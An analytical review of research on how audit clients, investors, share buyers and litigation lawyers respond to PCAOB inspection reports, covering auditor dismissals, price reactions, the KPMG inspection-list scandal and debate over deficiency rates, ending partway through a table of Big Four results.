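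Swanquist also examined a larger sample and found some evidence that clients of the smallest firms, where the PCAOB inspects a large proportion of the audits, reacted most. He found no evidence that the response had weakened since the first years of inspection, or that findings affected fees. Clients may have more reason to respond today because the reports come out sooner. The PCAOB now publishes reports on triennially inspected firms an average of five months after the inspection ends, compared with a typical eight months in the period that Lennox and Pittman studied.

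However, a client whose own audit was deficient may not need the published report to learn of the finding. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia studied individual inspected audits and found that clients were more likely to change auditors if their own audit resulted in a published finding. Since the report does not name these clients, many of them probably learned about the finding from their auditor. The same may be true of the clients in Swanquist's study. His result shows that they cared about the finding, but it is weaker evidence that publication informed them.

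Acito, Hogan and Mergenthaler (2018), in *The Effects of PCAOB Inspections on Auditor-Client Relationships*, found a limited response among clients of the Big Four. They identified the areas of accounting in which each firm had deficiencies and used text analysis to measure how important those areas were to each client. For instance, an airline that leases its aircraft would be highly exposed if its auditor had many findings about leases.

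Clients with greater exposure paid higher audit fees, though this depended on their bargaining power. Only smaller clients were more likely to change auditors when their exposure was high compared with what it would have been at a rival firm. Companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another tended to choose one that reduced their exposure. The size of the client therefore seems to matter as well as the size of the audit firm. A smaller company can leave a Big Four firm more easily than a multinational can, and some of these companies apparently paid attention to the inspectors' criticisms.

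### When the audit firm disputes the finding

In *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report*, Abbott, Buslepp and Notbohm (2018) examined 113 GAAP-deficient reports on 100 audit firms with 805 clients. Clients whose audit committees had accounting expertise were less likely to dismiss a firm that disputed the findings in its published response.

Expert committees also reacted most strongly to GAAP-deficient reports in the 2013 study. Together, the two results suggest that these committees consider the firm's side of the argument as well as the bad report itself. An accounting expert is better placed than other directors to judge whether an entry in the accounts broke the rules.

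Another possible explanation is that expert committees could see for themselves that the criticism was weak. Firms choose whether to dispute a finding, and those with a good case are probably more willing to do so. An expert committee might have kept such a firm even if the firm had published no reply. Under either explanation, the committee would have to understand the finding, so the result still counts against the idea that clients ignore the reports.

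Disputes made almost no difference to Lennox and Pittman's results. But those disputes covered findings of every severity, and Lennox and Pittman did not analyze clients with expert committees separately.

### How the market-share result can also be right

Lennox and Pittman found no clear relation between a firm's report and its net change in clients. In their test of severity, a category close to the GAAP-deficient class did not predict client changes either. This seems to weaken one way of reconciling their results with the other studies, which is that a response to a few serious reports could disappear in an average over all of them.

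That test probably included too few GAAP-deficient reports to distinguish anything but a large effect from chance. Abbott, Buslepp and Notbohm had only 113 such reports from a longer period, so the 545 reports from 2005 to 2007 presumably included few.

The two studies also use different measures. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang recorded whether each client dismissed its auditor. Lennox and Pittman measured the net change in each audit firm's number of clients, so a client gained can cancel out a client lost. The gains add a good deal of random variation, making a rise in dismissals harder to detect.

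By a rough calculation, dismissals could have doubled after a bad report, as they nearly did in Swanquist's sample, without producing a significant result in Lennox and Pittman's. The median firm in their sample had three clients. If each client has a 5 percent chance of dismissing the firm in a normal year, these losses reduce its score on their logarithmic measure by about 0.10 on average. If a bad report doubles the chance to 10 percent, the average reduction is about 0.20, or 0.10 more. The standard error of their comparison between clean reports and those with several weaknesses was 0.065, so the expected t-statistic for that difference is only about 1.5, too low to be significant.

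Movement between small firms explains less than it might seem to, because Lennox and Pittman compared these firms with each other. Such movement would leave small firms' total market share unchanged, but when a client leaves a firm with several weaknesses for one with a clean report, the first firm's share falls and the second's rises, which makes the difference between them easier to see.

Such movement could hide a response only if clients went to firms without a report, whose gains would not be in the sample, or to firms that also had weaknesses. For example, if a client left a GAAP-deficient firm for a GAAS-deficient one, Abbott, Gunny and Zhang would treat the move as avoiding a bad report, but a simple count of weaknesses might show no difference between the firms. Daugherty's figure of 12 percent suggests that such moves were uncommon.

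The difference in method and the small number of serious reports are therefore the best-supported explanations. The market-share result is also contested. *Essays on the Value of Audit Quality and Auditor Transparency for Clients* (Erinc, 2021) cites a 2013 study by Gunny and Zhang that did find that firms lost market share after negative inspections.

### Whether clients leave to get a better audit

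A client that leaves a criticized firm may want a better audit, or may only want to avoid association with that firm. The stronger response at companies with expert committees and large outside investors favours the first explanation. Departing clients' choice of new auditor is more ambiguous evidence. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports better audits and higher fees at small and midsize audit firms inspected annually than at those inspected every three years. Clients leaving a GAAP-deficient firm typically chose another firm inspected every three years, though they could have moved to one inspected annually. Some may have been unable to afford the higher fees. Those that chose a firm with no report had no inspection evidence that its work was any better.

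Erinc's thesis raises the more troubling possibility that some companies use the reports to avoid being caught. If inspectors criticize an audit firm's testing of revenue, the firm will probably test revenue more thoroughly, and the PCAOB may inspect that work again. A company inflating its revenue then has a reason to change auditors.

To test this, Erinc used shareholder class actions alleging misconduct between 2005 and 2018, and left out those that the courts had dismissed. The final sample has 1,178 company-years from 597 companies. For each company, he compared the words of the complaint with the words of its auditor's most recent report. He represented each document as a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that appear in many documents, and calculated

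similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching word frequencies, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors. In a simple example, only the words "revenue" and "lease" count, and both have equal weight. A complaint uses "revenue" three times and "lease" once. If the auditor's report uses "revenue" four times and never uses "lease", the similarity is 12 / (√10 × 4), or 0.95. If a rival's report uses "lease" four times and never uses "revenue", the similarity is 4 / (√10 × 4), or 0.32. The company's exposure is the similarity for its own auditor minus the average for the others, or 0.63 in this example. In the real sample, the average exposure was only 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

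An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in the probability of dismissal, which is large compared with the overall rate of 4 percent. These companies were less likely to dismiss an auditor with a higher share of deficient audits overall, so Erinc concludes that they worried about detection and cared little about audit quality.

His follow-up tests give some support to this conclusion:

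- Of the 55 companies that dismissed their auditor, 48 had been clients of the Big Four, but only 34 were afterwards. The others had moved to, or stayed with, firms that the PCAOB generally inspects less often.
- Where he could compare the old and new auditors, the new ones had a higher deficiency rate on average (37 percent compared with 32 percent).
- The link between exposure and dismissal was clear only at companies whose chief financial officer had been in the job a long time, and who therefore probably had more influence over the choice of auditor.
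- Companies that changed auditors faced a lawsuit on average 207 days later than similar companies that did not.

Even so, the evidence is fragile. Before adjusting for other factors, average exposure was almost the same at companies that dismissed their auditor (0.024) and at those that did not (0.022), so the result depends heavily on the statistical controls. Few companies dismissed their auditor, and exposure did not fall significantly after they changed auditors, although reducing it was supposedly the purpose. The lawsuits are also only allegations, and the sample omits companies whose misconduct never came to light.

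Most of the companies were clients of the Big Four, so these results cannot explain why clients left the small firms in the other studies. They do show that a dismissal related to a finding is poor evidence that the client wanted a better audit, unless the researcher also knows something about the client and which auditor it hired next.

In the thesis's second essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that ordinary companies had a modest preference for auditors with better inspection results. They treated each year's appointment as a choice between the Big Four and a single alternative representing all other firms. They assumed that the company chose the option it valued most, based on the fee, the length of the existing relationship, and the auditor's specialization and deficiency rate. The fees that rival firms would have charged are unknown, so they estimated them from the fees that companies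 actually paid.

Across 42,495 company-years, an improvement of one standard deviation in an audit firm's inspection performance raised the likelihood that a company would choose it by 2 percent on average. Fees and existing relationships mattered more. Companies below the median size valued better inspection results, which fits the view that smaller clients respond to them. The estimate was negative for larger companies. The model probably leaves out something that affects both a firm's findings and its appeal to large companies, such as the difficulty of the audits it takes on, since large companies are unlikely to prefer auditors with more deficient audits.

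### Client departures after the KPMG scandal

Inspection reports on the Big Four attract much less public attention than a criminal case. When KPMG's theft of inspection data became public, its clients had a much more visible reason to leave. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues studied how those clients responded.

In 2014, inspectors found deficiencies in 54 percent of the KPMG audits they examined. KPMG hired several people from the PCAOB, including the inspector Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of the audits due for inspection in 2015. He later obtained more lists from inside the PCAOB. KPMG received the 2016 list while its staff could still alter the work papers, in most cases after they had issued the audit opinion. It received the 2017 list while audits were still under way, and a partner who was warned about one of her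 clients reported the warning to her superiors. KPMG announced in April 2017 that six people would leave, and the authorities brought charges in January 2018. The court later sentenced David Middendorf, KPMG's former national head of audit quality, to a year and a day in prison.

McKenna and colleagues used the court record to identify inspected KPMG clients, about 64 in each year of their sample. They compared auditor changes in 2015 and 2016 with those in 2018 and 2019. Auditor turnover did not rise significantly among KPMG's clients as a whole, relative to clients of the other Big Four firms, but it did rise among the clients linked to the leaked lists (t = 2.85). These clients also paid KPMG less for services other than the audit. They may have bought fewer services to distance themselves from KPMG, or KPMG may have offered discounts to keep them.

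The contrast suggests that even a large client may leave a Big Four firm when a scandal involves its own audit. It does not show that publishing the names caused the departures. McKenna and colleagues treat the period from January 2018 as "after" the scandal, but the trial began in February 2019, so some clients probably left before the public could connect them with the scandal. Clients also might have left to protect their own reputations rather than to get better audits.

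KPMG may also have lost more of its other clients than the comparison suggests. The researchers left out companies without a Big Four auditor in the year observed, which removes clients that had just left KPMG for a smaller firm. They also seem to classify each company by its current auditor, so a client that had just moved to Deloitte would count as Deloitte's. The number of KPMG clients in their sample fell by 21 percent between 2015 and 2019, from 748 to 592, while the number at the other three firms fell by 10 percent. Mergers, delistings and missing data may explain some of this gap.

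Still, most of KPMG's clients stayed through a scandal far more serious than an ordinary inspection report. So large companies may keep a Big Four auditor after a bad report even if they take it seriously.

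## The view that investors react when a report can be linked to a company

Investors can sell shares in seconds after a bad inspection report, but an audit committee needs much longer to change auditors. Share prices might therefore reflect concerns too slight to make a client leave its auditor. Some researchers argue that prices do react, but only when investors can tell which company a finding is about. On this view, investors would make more use of reports that named the clients.

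There is good evidence that investors react to inspection reports when a company's audit firm is very small. It is less certain that anonymity explains the lack of reaction for clients of large audit firms, because they differ from clients of very small ones in other ways.

### What an unnamed finding is worth

Because clients are anonymous, a finding barely changes the expected value of any one client at a firm as large as Deloitte, but can change it noticeably at a very small firm. Suppose again that investors would take 5 percent off a client's share price if they knew its audit was the one deficient audit in a report. That figure is generous, because Chen and Conaway (2022), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, note that shares in the pawnbroker EZCORP fell by 5 percent on the day it announced a restatement, and most Part I.A findings never lead to one.

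If the audit firm has three clients, the expected loss for each is 5 percent × 1/3, or about 1.7 percent. If it has 1,000 clients, the expected loss is 5 percent × 1/1,000, or 0.005 percent. On a $50 share, those losses are about 83 cents and a quarter of a cent. A large firm's report usually lists more than one deficient audit, but even ten would raise the loss to only two and a half cents.

Researchers could detect the 1.7 percent loss but not the 0.005 percent loss. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the report, a client's abnormal return over the days around publication has a standard deviation of 4 percent. If clients' returns are independent, the standard error of the average over n clients is 4/√n percent. With about 23 clients of three-client firms, a loss of 1.7 percent would have a t-statistic of 2. For a loss of 0.005 percent to reach the same t-statistic, researchers would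 need about 2.56 million clients, or 2,560 reports on firms with 1,000 clients each. A study of large audit firms would therefore find no reaction even if every investor read every report on the day it came out.

Share prices also already reflect what investors expect a report to contain. Suppose an audit firm has a single client, and investors know that inspectors find fault with a third of such audits. If a finding would lower the share price by 5 percent, the share already trades about 1.7 percent below where it would trade if investors were sure of a clean report. A clean report then raises the price by about 1.7 percent, and a deficient one lowers it by about 3.3 percent. Because clean reports are twice as common, the average reaction over all reports is zero. To test whether investors use the reports, researchers therefore have to measure reactions to clean and deficient reports separately.

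### Prices after clean and deficient reports

Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues make this distinction in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper posted on the PCAOB's website. They call a company identifiable if its audit firm has so few clients that the inspection outcome is almost specific to that company. They collected the publication dates of the PCAOB's reports by hand and measured abnormal returns around them.

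Companies that investors could link to a particular inspection result had positive abnormal returns after reports without deficiencies and negative ones after reports with deficiencies. Companies that investors could not link to a particular result showed no price response. The difference in returns between the two kinds of report persisted in a range of further tests and was larger when the information was more timely.

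This is the pattern we would expect from the arithmetic. The rise after clean reports is especially useful evidence because it would be hard to explain if investors merely disliked any news of a regulator looking at their company's auditor. But the abstract gives only the direction of the returns, so it is much better evidence that investors learned something than of how much the reports matter to a company's value.

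The result is also better evidence than any of the client-switching studies that publication itself informs people. Clients may already have heard of a finding from their auditor, but outside shareholders normally have no such source. If the share price moves in the direction the finding implies when the report comes out, some traders probably learned of the finding from the report or from someone who had read it.

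An earlier version of the paper, *Market-Based Incentives for Optimal Audit Quality*, describes responses as "muted" for companies that are harder to link to an inspection, which could mean small reactions instead of none. Its abstract also states more directly that reactions to late reports are weaker because the delay makes the reports less informative. An online encyclopedia entry on Martin C. Schmalz, one of the paper's 14 authors, dates this version to December 2024.

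Two of the authors have led the PCAOB's economics office. Schmalz was its chief economist until May 2025, and Joshua White was acting chief economist until the PCAOB announced his successor that December. The PCAOB has an interest in showing that its reports are informative, although it says it does not evaluate its researchers' conclusions and that working papers are preliminary. The paper also implies that most of the market learns nothing from the reports in their present form, which is unflattering to the PCAOB.

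A more serious difficulty is that identifiable companies are, by definition, clients of the smallest audit firms. These companies tend to be small. Fewer analysts follow them, and investors know little about their auditors from other sources, so any news about the reliability of their accounts may move their share prices more. A multinational audited by Deloitte differs in all these respects, so its share price might not react even if an inspection report named it.

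Comparing similar small companies would help separate these explanations. Suppose one company's auditor has two clients and another's has 40, and each auditor's report lists one deficient audit. If anonymity matters, the expected loss at the first company is 20 times that at the second. If company size matters instead, investors should react about equally to both reports.

Investors' response to findings may also differ between types of asset. Dee, Gunny and Strawser, in *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, studied findings on fair value, which means carrying assets at an estimate of their market price. They inferred investors' opinion of the reported values from how risky the market judged the assets to be. Where inspectors had criticized more fair-value work, investors appeared to think better of the reporting of "level 2" assets, which companies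 value using observable market data. They found no such link for "level 3" assets, whose values depend on the company's own assumptions.

A likely reason is that auditors improve the work that inspectors criticize, and can do so more easily when there are market data to check against. A finding would then be bad news about the last audit but also a sign that the next will be better. If the company can be identified, the bad news concerns its own published accounts and probably outweighs the expected improvement. If an audit firm has 1,000 clients, almost none had the deficient audit, but all may get more careful work afterwards. The two effects could partly cancel out, which is another reason a lack of reaction does not show that nobody read the report.

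Some investors consider most findings unimportant. NACD cites interviews with institutional investors, commissioned by the Center for Audit Quality, in which certain investors regarded deficiencies as immaterial unless they led to a restatement. The audit profession has an interest in that opinion, but the opinion is reasonable because restatements after inspections are so rare.

### When the news came out, and how many times

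Acito and colleagues had good reason to collect publication dates by hand. A report can be published weeks after the date printed on it, as Deloitte's latest one was. In that case, a test of share prices around the printed date would measure price changes from before investors could read the report.

An earlier undergraduate thesis, Wade's (2014) *PCAOB Inspections and Market Repercussions; Is There A Relationship?*, examines the returns of all companies whose auditors were inspected in 2012 and compares the Big Four with other annually inspected firms. It reports that investors responded to the inspection reports, typically by pushing prices up, and concludes that they used the reports in their decisions. This appears to contradict Acito and colleagues, who found no reaction where investors could not identify the companies.

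The evidence in Wade's thesis is much weaker. Wade measures returns around the date on each report, which may not be when investors first saw it. The reactions were also typically positive, which is odd. If investors had known roughly what to expect, some companies' share prices would have risen and others would have fallen, unless that year's reports were better than expected.

The largest problem is that very few audit firms account for most of the companies. When a large firm's report comes out, all its clients have the same event date, and anything else that affects many of them on that day will look like a reaction to the report. Subtracting the market's return removes only part of this shared movement. If N companies each have an abnormal return with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

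standard error of the average = (σ / √N) × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For example, take 500 clients whose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percent. If the returns are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.18 percent, and an average abnormal return of 0.5 percent has a t-statistic of 2.8, which looks like strong evidence of a reaction. If each pair of returns has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.91 percent and the t-statistic falls to 0.5, which is no evidence of a reaction. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews event-study methods and describes work on company mergers by Salinger, who showed that ignoring such correlation can make researchers find an effect far too often when there is none.

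Adding more large audit firms to a study hardly helps, because the PCAOB now publishes their reports together. A study of one such release would have thousands of companies but only one date. Small audit firms offer a better test if their reports appear on many different days. Comparing clients of firms with clean and deficient reports also helps when both kinds of report are published on the same day, because news that affects both groups equally cancels out.

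### What a deficient auditor costs a company selling shares

Investors have more reason to look into a company's auditor when the company asks them for money. A listed company that sells new shares (a seasoned equity offering) usually has to price them below the previous day's market price. Buyers know that managers understand the business better than they do, and that managers prefer to sell shares when the price is too high. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of overpaying. A trustworthy audit should reduce that risk, and therefore the discount.

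In *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* (2023), Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues studied 864 offerings by clients of triennially inspected audit firms and 2,776 by clients of annually inspected ones, all between 2006 and 2019. They classified the triennially inspected firms by whether the inspection report was clean, and also used the deficiency rate for both groups.

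Among clients of triennially inspected firms, the discount was 1.7 percentage points larger if the auditor's inspection report identified deficiencies. That is roughly a sixth of the average discount, which was about 10 percent. A company selling shares worth $20 million at the previous day's price would raise about $340,000 less than a similar company whose auditor's report identified none. The result was similar when the deficiency rate was used instead.

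The buyers in these offerings only needed to know who audited the company, which is public, and whether that auditor's inspection report was clean. They did not need to know which audits the inspectors had criticized. This link is looser than the one in Acito and colleagues' study, since a triennially inspected firm can have dozens of clients. But a finding on another client's audit is still evidence about the auditor, and a buyer who knows little else about the auditor may give it some weight.

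The link between the report and the discount was stronger in some circumstances than in others:

- It was concentrated in companies that few analysts followed, where buyers had less other information to go on.
- It was stronger where the company had disclosed a material weakness in its internal control. Errors are more likely to enter such a company's accounts, and a poor auditor is less likely to catch them.
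- It was weaker where the auditor had issued a going-concern warning. Abbott and colleagues suggest that buyers of these shares think less about the assurance an audit provides and more about whether they could recover losses from the auditor.

The deficiency rate did not predict the discount for clients of annually inspected firms. Abbott and colleagues had expected a weaker signal for these firms because they have established names and the PCAOB inspects a much smaller percentage of their audits. Also, none of the annually inspected firms in the sample received a clean report, so buyers could distinguish between them only by their number of deficiencies.

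The study measures the discount over two days, but the inspection report may have come out a year or more earlier, so buyers may never have looked at it. A company with poor accounts may choose a poor auditor, and buyers may notice the poor accounts directly. The PCAOB does not write its reports with any particular share offering in mind, so the offering cannot have caused the finding, but this other explanation remains possible.

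Deficient reports from the previous two years predicted larger discounts, and older ones did not. This is partial evidence that buyers used the reports, because an old report should predict the discount about as well as a recent one if buyers were reacting only to the kind of company that hires a weak auditor. Abbott and colleagues call this evidence statistically weak.

The larger discount can be consistent with the fall in share prices on publication. If the market has already marked a company down, the previous day's price includes that loss, and the discount is a further reduction from that price. New buyers still worry that managers know things they do not, and a deficient auditor adds to that worry.

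### Lawyers as readers

Lawyers for shareholders who have lost money may have the strongest reason to read an old inspection report. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) summarizes research by Brant Christensen, Nathan Lundstrom and Nathan Newton, who found that reports with deficiencies led to more lawsuits against the audit firm. After a bankruptcy or similar event gives shareholders a reason to sue, their lawyers find a public record of the auditor's earlier failures, which makes the case look stronger.

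Every report carries a warning that it is not an exhaustive rating of the firm. Lundstrom, a former auditor, said the law that created the PCAOB was also meant to avoid giving litigants a "roadmap for a lawsuit". "We find people don't really listen to that", he said.

The relation held for smaller audit firms but not necessarily for the Big Four. Lundstrom reasons that lawyers can learn about a large firm from many sources, while an inspection report on a small one may contain information they could not get elsewhere. Abbott and colleagues explain the discount on new shares in a similar way.

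Firms with deficient reports may also attract lawsuits because their audits are worse. Comparing lawsuits over similar bankruptcies shortly before and shortly after publication would help separate the two explanations, since the audits would be similar in quality and only the public record would differ. Even if poor audits explain part of the result, lawyers plausibly look up the reports, because doing so takes little time and they may gain a good deal from it.

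Client anonymity matters less to a lawyer than to an ordinary shareholder. The lawyer already knows which company failed and who audited it, and uses the report as evidence of the audit firm's practices. A shareholder deciding whether to keep a share has to work out whether the findings apply to that company, usually for a gain of a few cents a share. Readership therefore seems to depend on what people stand to gain as well as on whether they can identify the client.

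### Trust in inspection without reading the reports

Investors may also trust a company's accounts more because they know the PCAOB inspects its auditor, even if they never read a report. Several well-known studies find that PCAOB inspection affects markets in this way. Most of them don't test whether the reports are informative, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that they are.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices respond to earnings news. They defined the news as the difference between a company's annual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast, and estimated

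abnormal return over three days = constant + response coefficient × earnings news

A company's share price moves more on earnings news, good or bad, when investors believe the reported figures than when they suspect the figures are wrong. A larger coefficient therefore suggests that investors find the accounts more credible.

The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began annual inspections of all large firms in 2004, and phased in inspections of small firms over three years from 2004. For large audit firms, Gipper and colleagues compared American companies with US-listed foreign companies whose auditors were outside the first inspections. For small firms, they compared clients of auditors that had already been inspected with clients of auditors still awaiting their first inspection.

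Share prices responded almost 20 percent more strongly to earnings news at clients of the large audit firms. An earnings surprise that had previously moved a share price by 2 percent would now move it by about 2.4 percent. The response also rose at clients of small firms, and trading increased around the publication of annual reports. The effect on prices was concentrated in profitable companies, because losses are a poor guide to future earnings and investors respond weakly to them anyway.

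Other reforms of the period, especially the new rules on internal control, might have caused the change. But the results were even stronger at companies exempt from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on internal control, and former clients of Arthur Andersen did not account for them. This makes inspection a convincing explanation for at least part of the increase.

This does not show that investors read the inspection reports. Gipper and colleagues say they deliberately did not focus on the reports. They compared companies by whether inspections had begun, not by what inspectors found. At the large firms, the effect became statistically significant after the PCAOB released its reports on the 2003 inspections, but it grew stronger after the full inspections of 2004. The reports might have caused the effect, though better audits or general knowledge that inspections had started could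 explain the same timing.

A study by Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton separates the two possibilities more directly. According to Abbott and colleagues, it found that foreign companies listed in the United States had a lower estimated cost of equity (the return investors require for holding the shares) if their home country allowed PCAOB inspections. The findings in the inspection reports made little difference. Investors apparently expected inspection to improve audits before they saw the results.

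Aobdia and Shroff also studied audit firms outside the United States, because every US firm that audits a listed company is subject to inspection, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison. Jenkins (2016) reports their results in *PCAOB Inspections*, using a summary by the research company Audit Analytics. The average inspected firm gained 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of audit market share relative to firms without inspections, an increase of 3.5 to 6.4 percent. In countries with more corruption, firms with good inspection outcomes gained 0.5 to 1.4 points. In less corrupt countries, the change was between −0.4 and 0.4 points.

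Clients seem to have valued inspection most where they had the least reason to trust local institutions. That could happen without anyone reading a report, since an audit firm can tell companies that the American regulator inspects it. But the market share of firms that received substantial criticism did not change, which suggests that the content of the reports mattered too. Clients may have learned of the criticism from the reports or the audit firms, or noticed the poor work themselves.

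Chen and Conaway studied American multinationals. The American auditor signs the opinion but often relies on a foreign firm, called a component auditor, to check the overseas business. Component auditors can account for half of the total audit hours. Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect these firms, usually citing legal conflicts or sovereignty, but later allowed inspections.

Chen and Conaway studied news of such decisions between 2010 and 2018. They found that when a country denied access, the shares of multinationals with large operations there fell by an average of 43 basis points (0.43 percent). The shares rose by 72 basis points when the country later granted access. For the average company in their sample, the loss was about $45 million and the later gain about $75 million. These are reactions to the prospect of inspection, because no new findings are available on the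 day a country refuses or grants access.

Chen and Conaway also found that investors responded to the reports themselves, positively when component auditors received clean reports and negatively when these firms failed to fix quality control problems. These reactions are harder to reconcile with the idea that only clients of tiny audit firms react, since multinationals are large and a component auditor does only part of the audit. The negative reaction may be easier to explain than the positive one. Unremedied quality control faults apply to the whole audit firm, so an investor does not need to know which audits the inspectors examined.

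## The view that deficiency rates are misread as grades of audit quality

Most studies of clients and investors assume that a firm with more findings does worse audits, but the audit profession disputes this. It argues that a deficiency rate reflects gaps in the evidence for a few audits, most of which inspectors picked because they looked risky, and that readers are wrong to treat it as a grade for the whole firm. If the profession is right, clients and investors who ignore the rates may understand them better than those who act on them.

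The profession is right that the latest deficiency rates can't be used to rank the Big Four. Its suggestion that inspection findings are of little use in judging the accounts is less convincing, because companies whose audits had findings restate somewhat more often. Its argument also does not explain why the Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year.

### The profession's case

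The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, published *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) a week after the August 2026 reports came out. It says that because inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risk areas, the results may not represent a firm's work or be comparable between firms or years. The Center also points out that a finding doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, and that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. In the Center's own survey, 80 percent of institutional investors agreed that performance measures without enough context are inadequate for evaluating an audit or a firm.

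The PCAOB accepts much of this view. It cautions in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) that its inspection results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms".

The PCAOB reviewed 780 audits in 2025, 312 of them at the six largest firms. Of those 312, 39 had a Part I.A finding, and one of the 39 led to a restatement. Inspectors cannot examine the client's books, which limits how many accounting errors they can uncover.

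A count of restatements also omits wrong opinions on internal control. In 2023 and 2024 combined, inspectors found 40 deficient audits at Ernst & Young (EY). Four of these, or one in ten, turned out to have an incorrect opinion, but only one of the four clients restated its accounts. In the other three cases, the client and EY revised their reports on internal control, and one of these clients also corrected a required disclosure.

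The profession warns against reading deficiency rates as grades of audit quality, but it also uses them that way. The Center for Audit Quality takes this year's drop in the rates as a sign of "meaningful progress", although it says that years may not be comparable. EY put a chart of its deficiency rate among the key figures in a 2025 report for audit committees and investors.

### How often audit opinions prove wrong

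In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue that an audit should be judged by whether it accurately and reliably identifies material misstatements (errors large enough to matter to investors). By this measure, testing and documentation are only means to an accurate opinion. One of the four researchers, Swanquist, also wrote the dissertation on client dismissals. He holds a professorship named after Ernst and Young, though the four declare no competing interests.

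They find that serious restatements have been fairly rare since 2007 and seem to be getting rarer. They compare the rate with 5 percent, a common rule of thumb for the acceptable risk of a wrong opinion. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose such restatements is about 0.025 percent of the market's average value in a year. A PCAOB chair had called a 46 percent deficiency rate "unacceptably high", and they reply that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate.

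They also compare findings with restatements over a much longer period than the Center does. From August 2004 to July 2021, the PCAOB found 4,412 deficient audits and uncovered 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits. The researchers consider this surprisingly few because inspectors mostly chose high-risk audits.

To test whether their definition matches what audit committees want, they asked 17 committee members to make 12 choices each between pairs of imaginary audit teams. The teams differed in six ways, including their inspection results and how many of their last ten opinions had been accurate. Accuracy influenced the choices most, but its lead over good communication could have been due to chance.

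This result may partly reflect how widely the teams differed on each measure. The least accurate team had got four of its last ten opinions wrong, far worse than almost any real auditor, while the team with the weakest inspection record was only "worse than average". The sample was also small, at about 7 percent of the people approached.

A record of accurate opinions is weak evidence of how well an auditor works, because most accounts are correct before the audit begins. Suppose that 5 percent of companies' draft accounts contain a material error. An auditor who does no work and approves everything is right 95 percent of the time, while one who catches four errors in five is right 99 percent of the time. Over ten audits, the careful auditor has a 90 percent chance of a perfect record, and the idle one has a 60 percent chance. An inspector who opened the idle auditor's files would see at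 once that the work had not been done.

Doxey and colleagues discuss a similar example and answer that people object to the idle auditor because it would miss an error if there were one. They see this as a concern about long-run accuracy, so they see no need to include the audit process in the definition of audit quality. Their definition may be right, but a company choosing an auditor this year has to decide before long-run accuracy is known.

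Restatements also reveal only the errors that somebody discovers. Nobody knows what fraction that is, but if it were a third, a restatement rate of 2 percent would imply an error rate of 6 percent. The researchers cite one estimate that 41 percent of companies were materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and another that between 2 and 22 percent of chief executives misstate earnings each year. But they doubt that undetected errors are common, partly because regulators who look for them find few. Of 6,702 company-years in which the SEC questioned a company's filings, only 211 had restatements that seemed related to its questions.

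### What a finding says about an audit

Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data, which identify the inspected audits, to test whether inspection findings coincide with other signs of a poor audit. His working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 inspected audits of accounts for 2003 to 2012, of which 27 percent had a finding.

Clients eventually restated their accounts in 15 percent of the audits with a finding and 10 percent of those without. Companies with findings were also more likely to report a very small profit (17 percent compared with 13 percent), which can be a sign that managers adjusted the accounts to avoid reporting a loss. Their earnings also depended more on unusual accruals, accounting adjustments that involve judgement and no immediate cash. These links remained when Aobdia controlled for company size, complexity and other factors,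 and when he tried to correct for the way inspectors choose audits.

So findings contain some information about the accounts, but they identify bad accounts poorly. In a group of 1,000 inspected audits with Aobdia's averages, 270 have a finding and 730 do not. About 41 restatements follow the audits with a finding and about 73 follow the others, so nearly two thirds of the restatements follow audits in which inspectors found nothing seriously wrong. All the public measures together explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation in findings. Aobdia suggests this may be because public measures reflect the client's own accounting as well as the auditor's work, and because inspectors examine only parts of each audit.

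Aobdia's restatement rate is much higher than the Center's because he includes any later restatement for accounting errors or fraud, whoever discovered the problem, while the Center counts only those that resulted from the inspection. Inspections therefore rarely lead to restatements, although restatements overall were less rare among inspected companies in his period.

Much of the gap between the 15 and 10 percent restatement rates may reflect errors that inspectors found, rather than show that a finding predicts errors they missed. Over the longer period that Doxey and colleagues cite, inspectors uncovered one restatement for about every 19 deficient audits, or 5 percent, which is as large as the gap. This comparison is rough because the periods and samples differ. The results for small profits and accruals are less open to this objection, because they do not depend on anyone correcting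 the accounts later.

Aobdia's evidence concerns individual audits, and it gives an audit committee reason to take a finding on its own company's audit seriously. To judge a whole audit firm, a reader also has to know how well the inspected audits represent the firm's other audits.

### Why the latest rates cannot rank the Big Four

The table shows how many of the audits inspected each year at the six largest firms had a Part I.A finding. The counts for most firms come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and EY's findings come from its inspection report.

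| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
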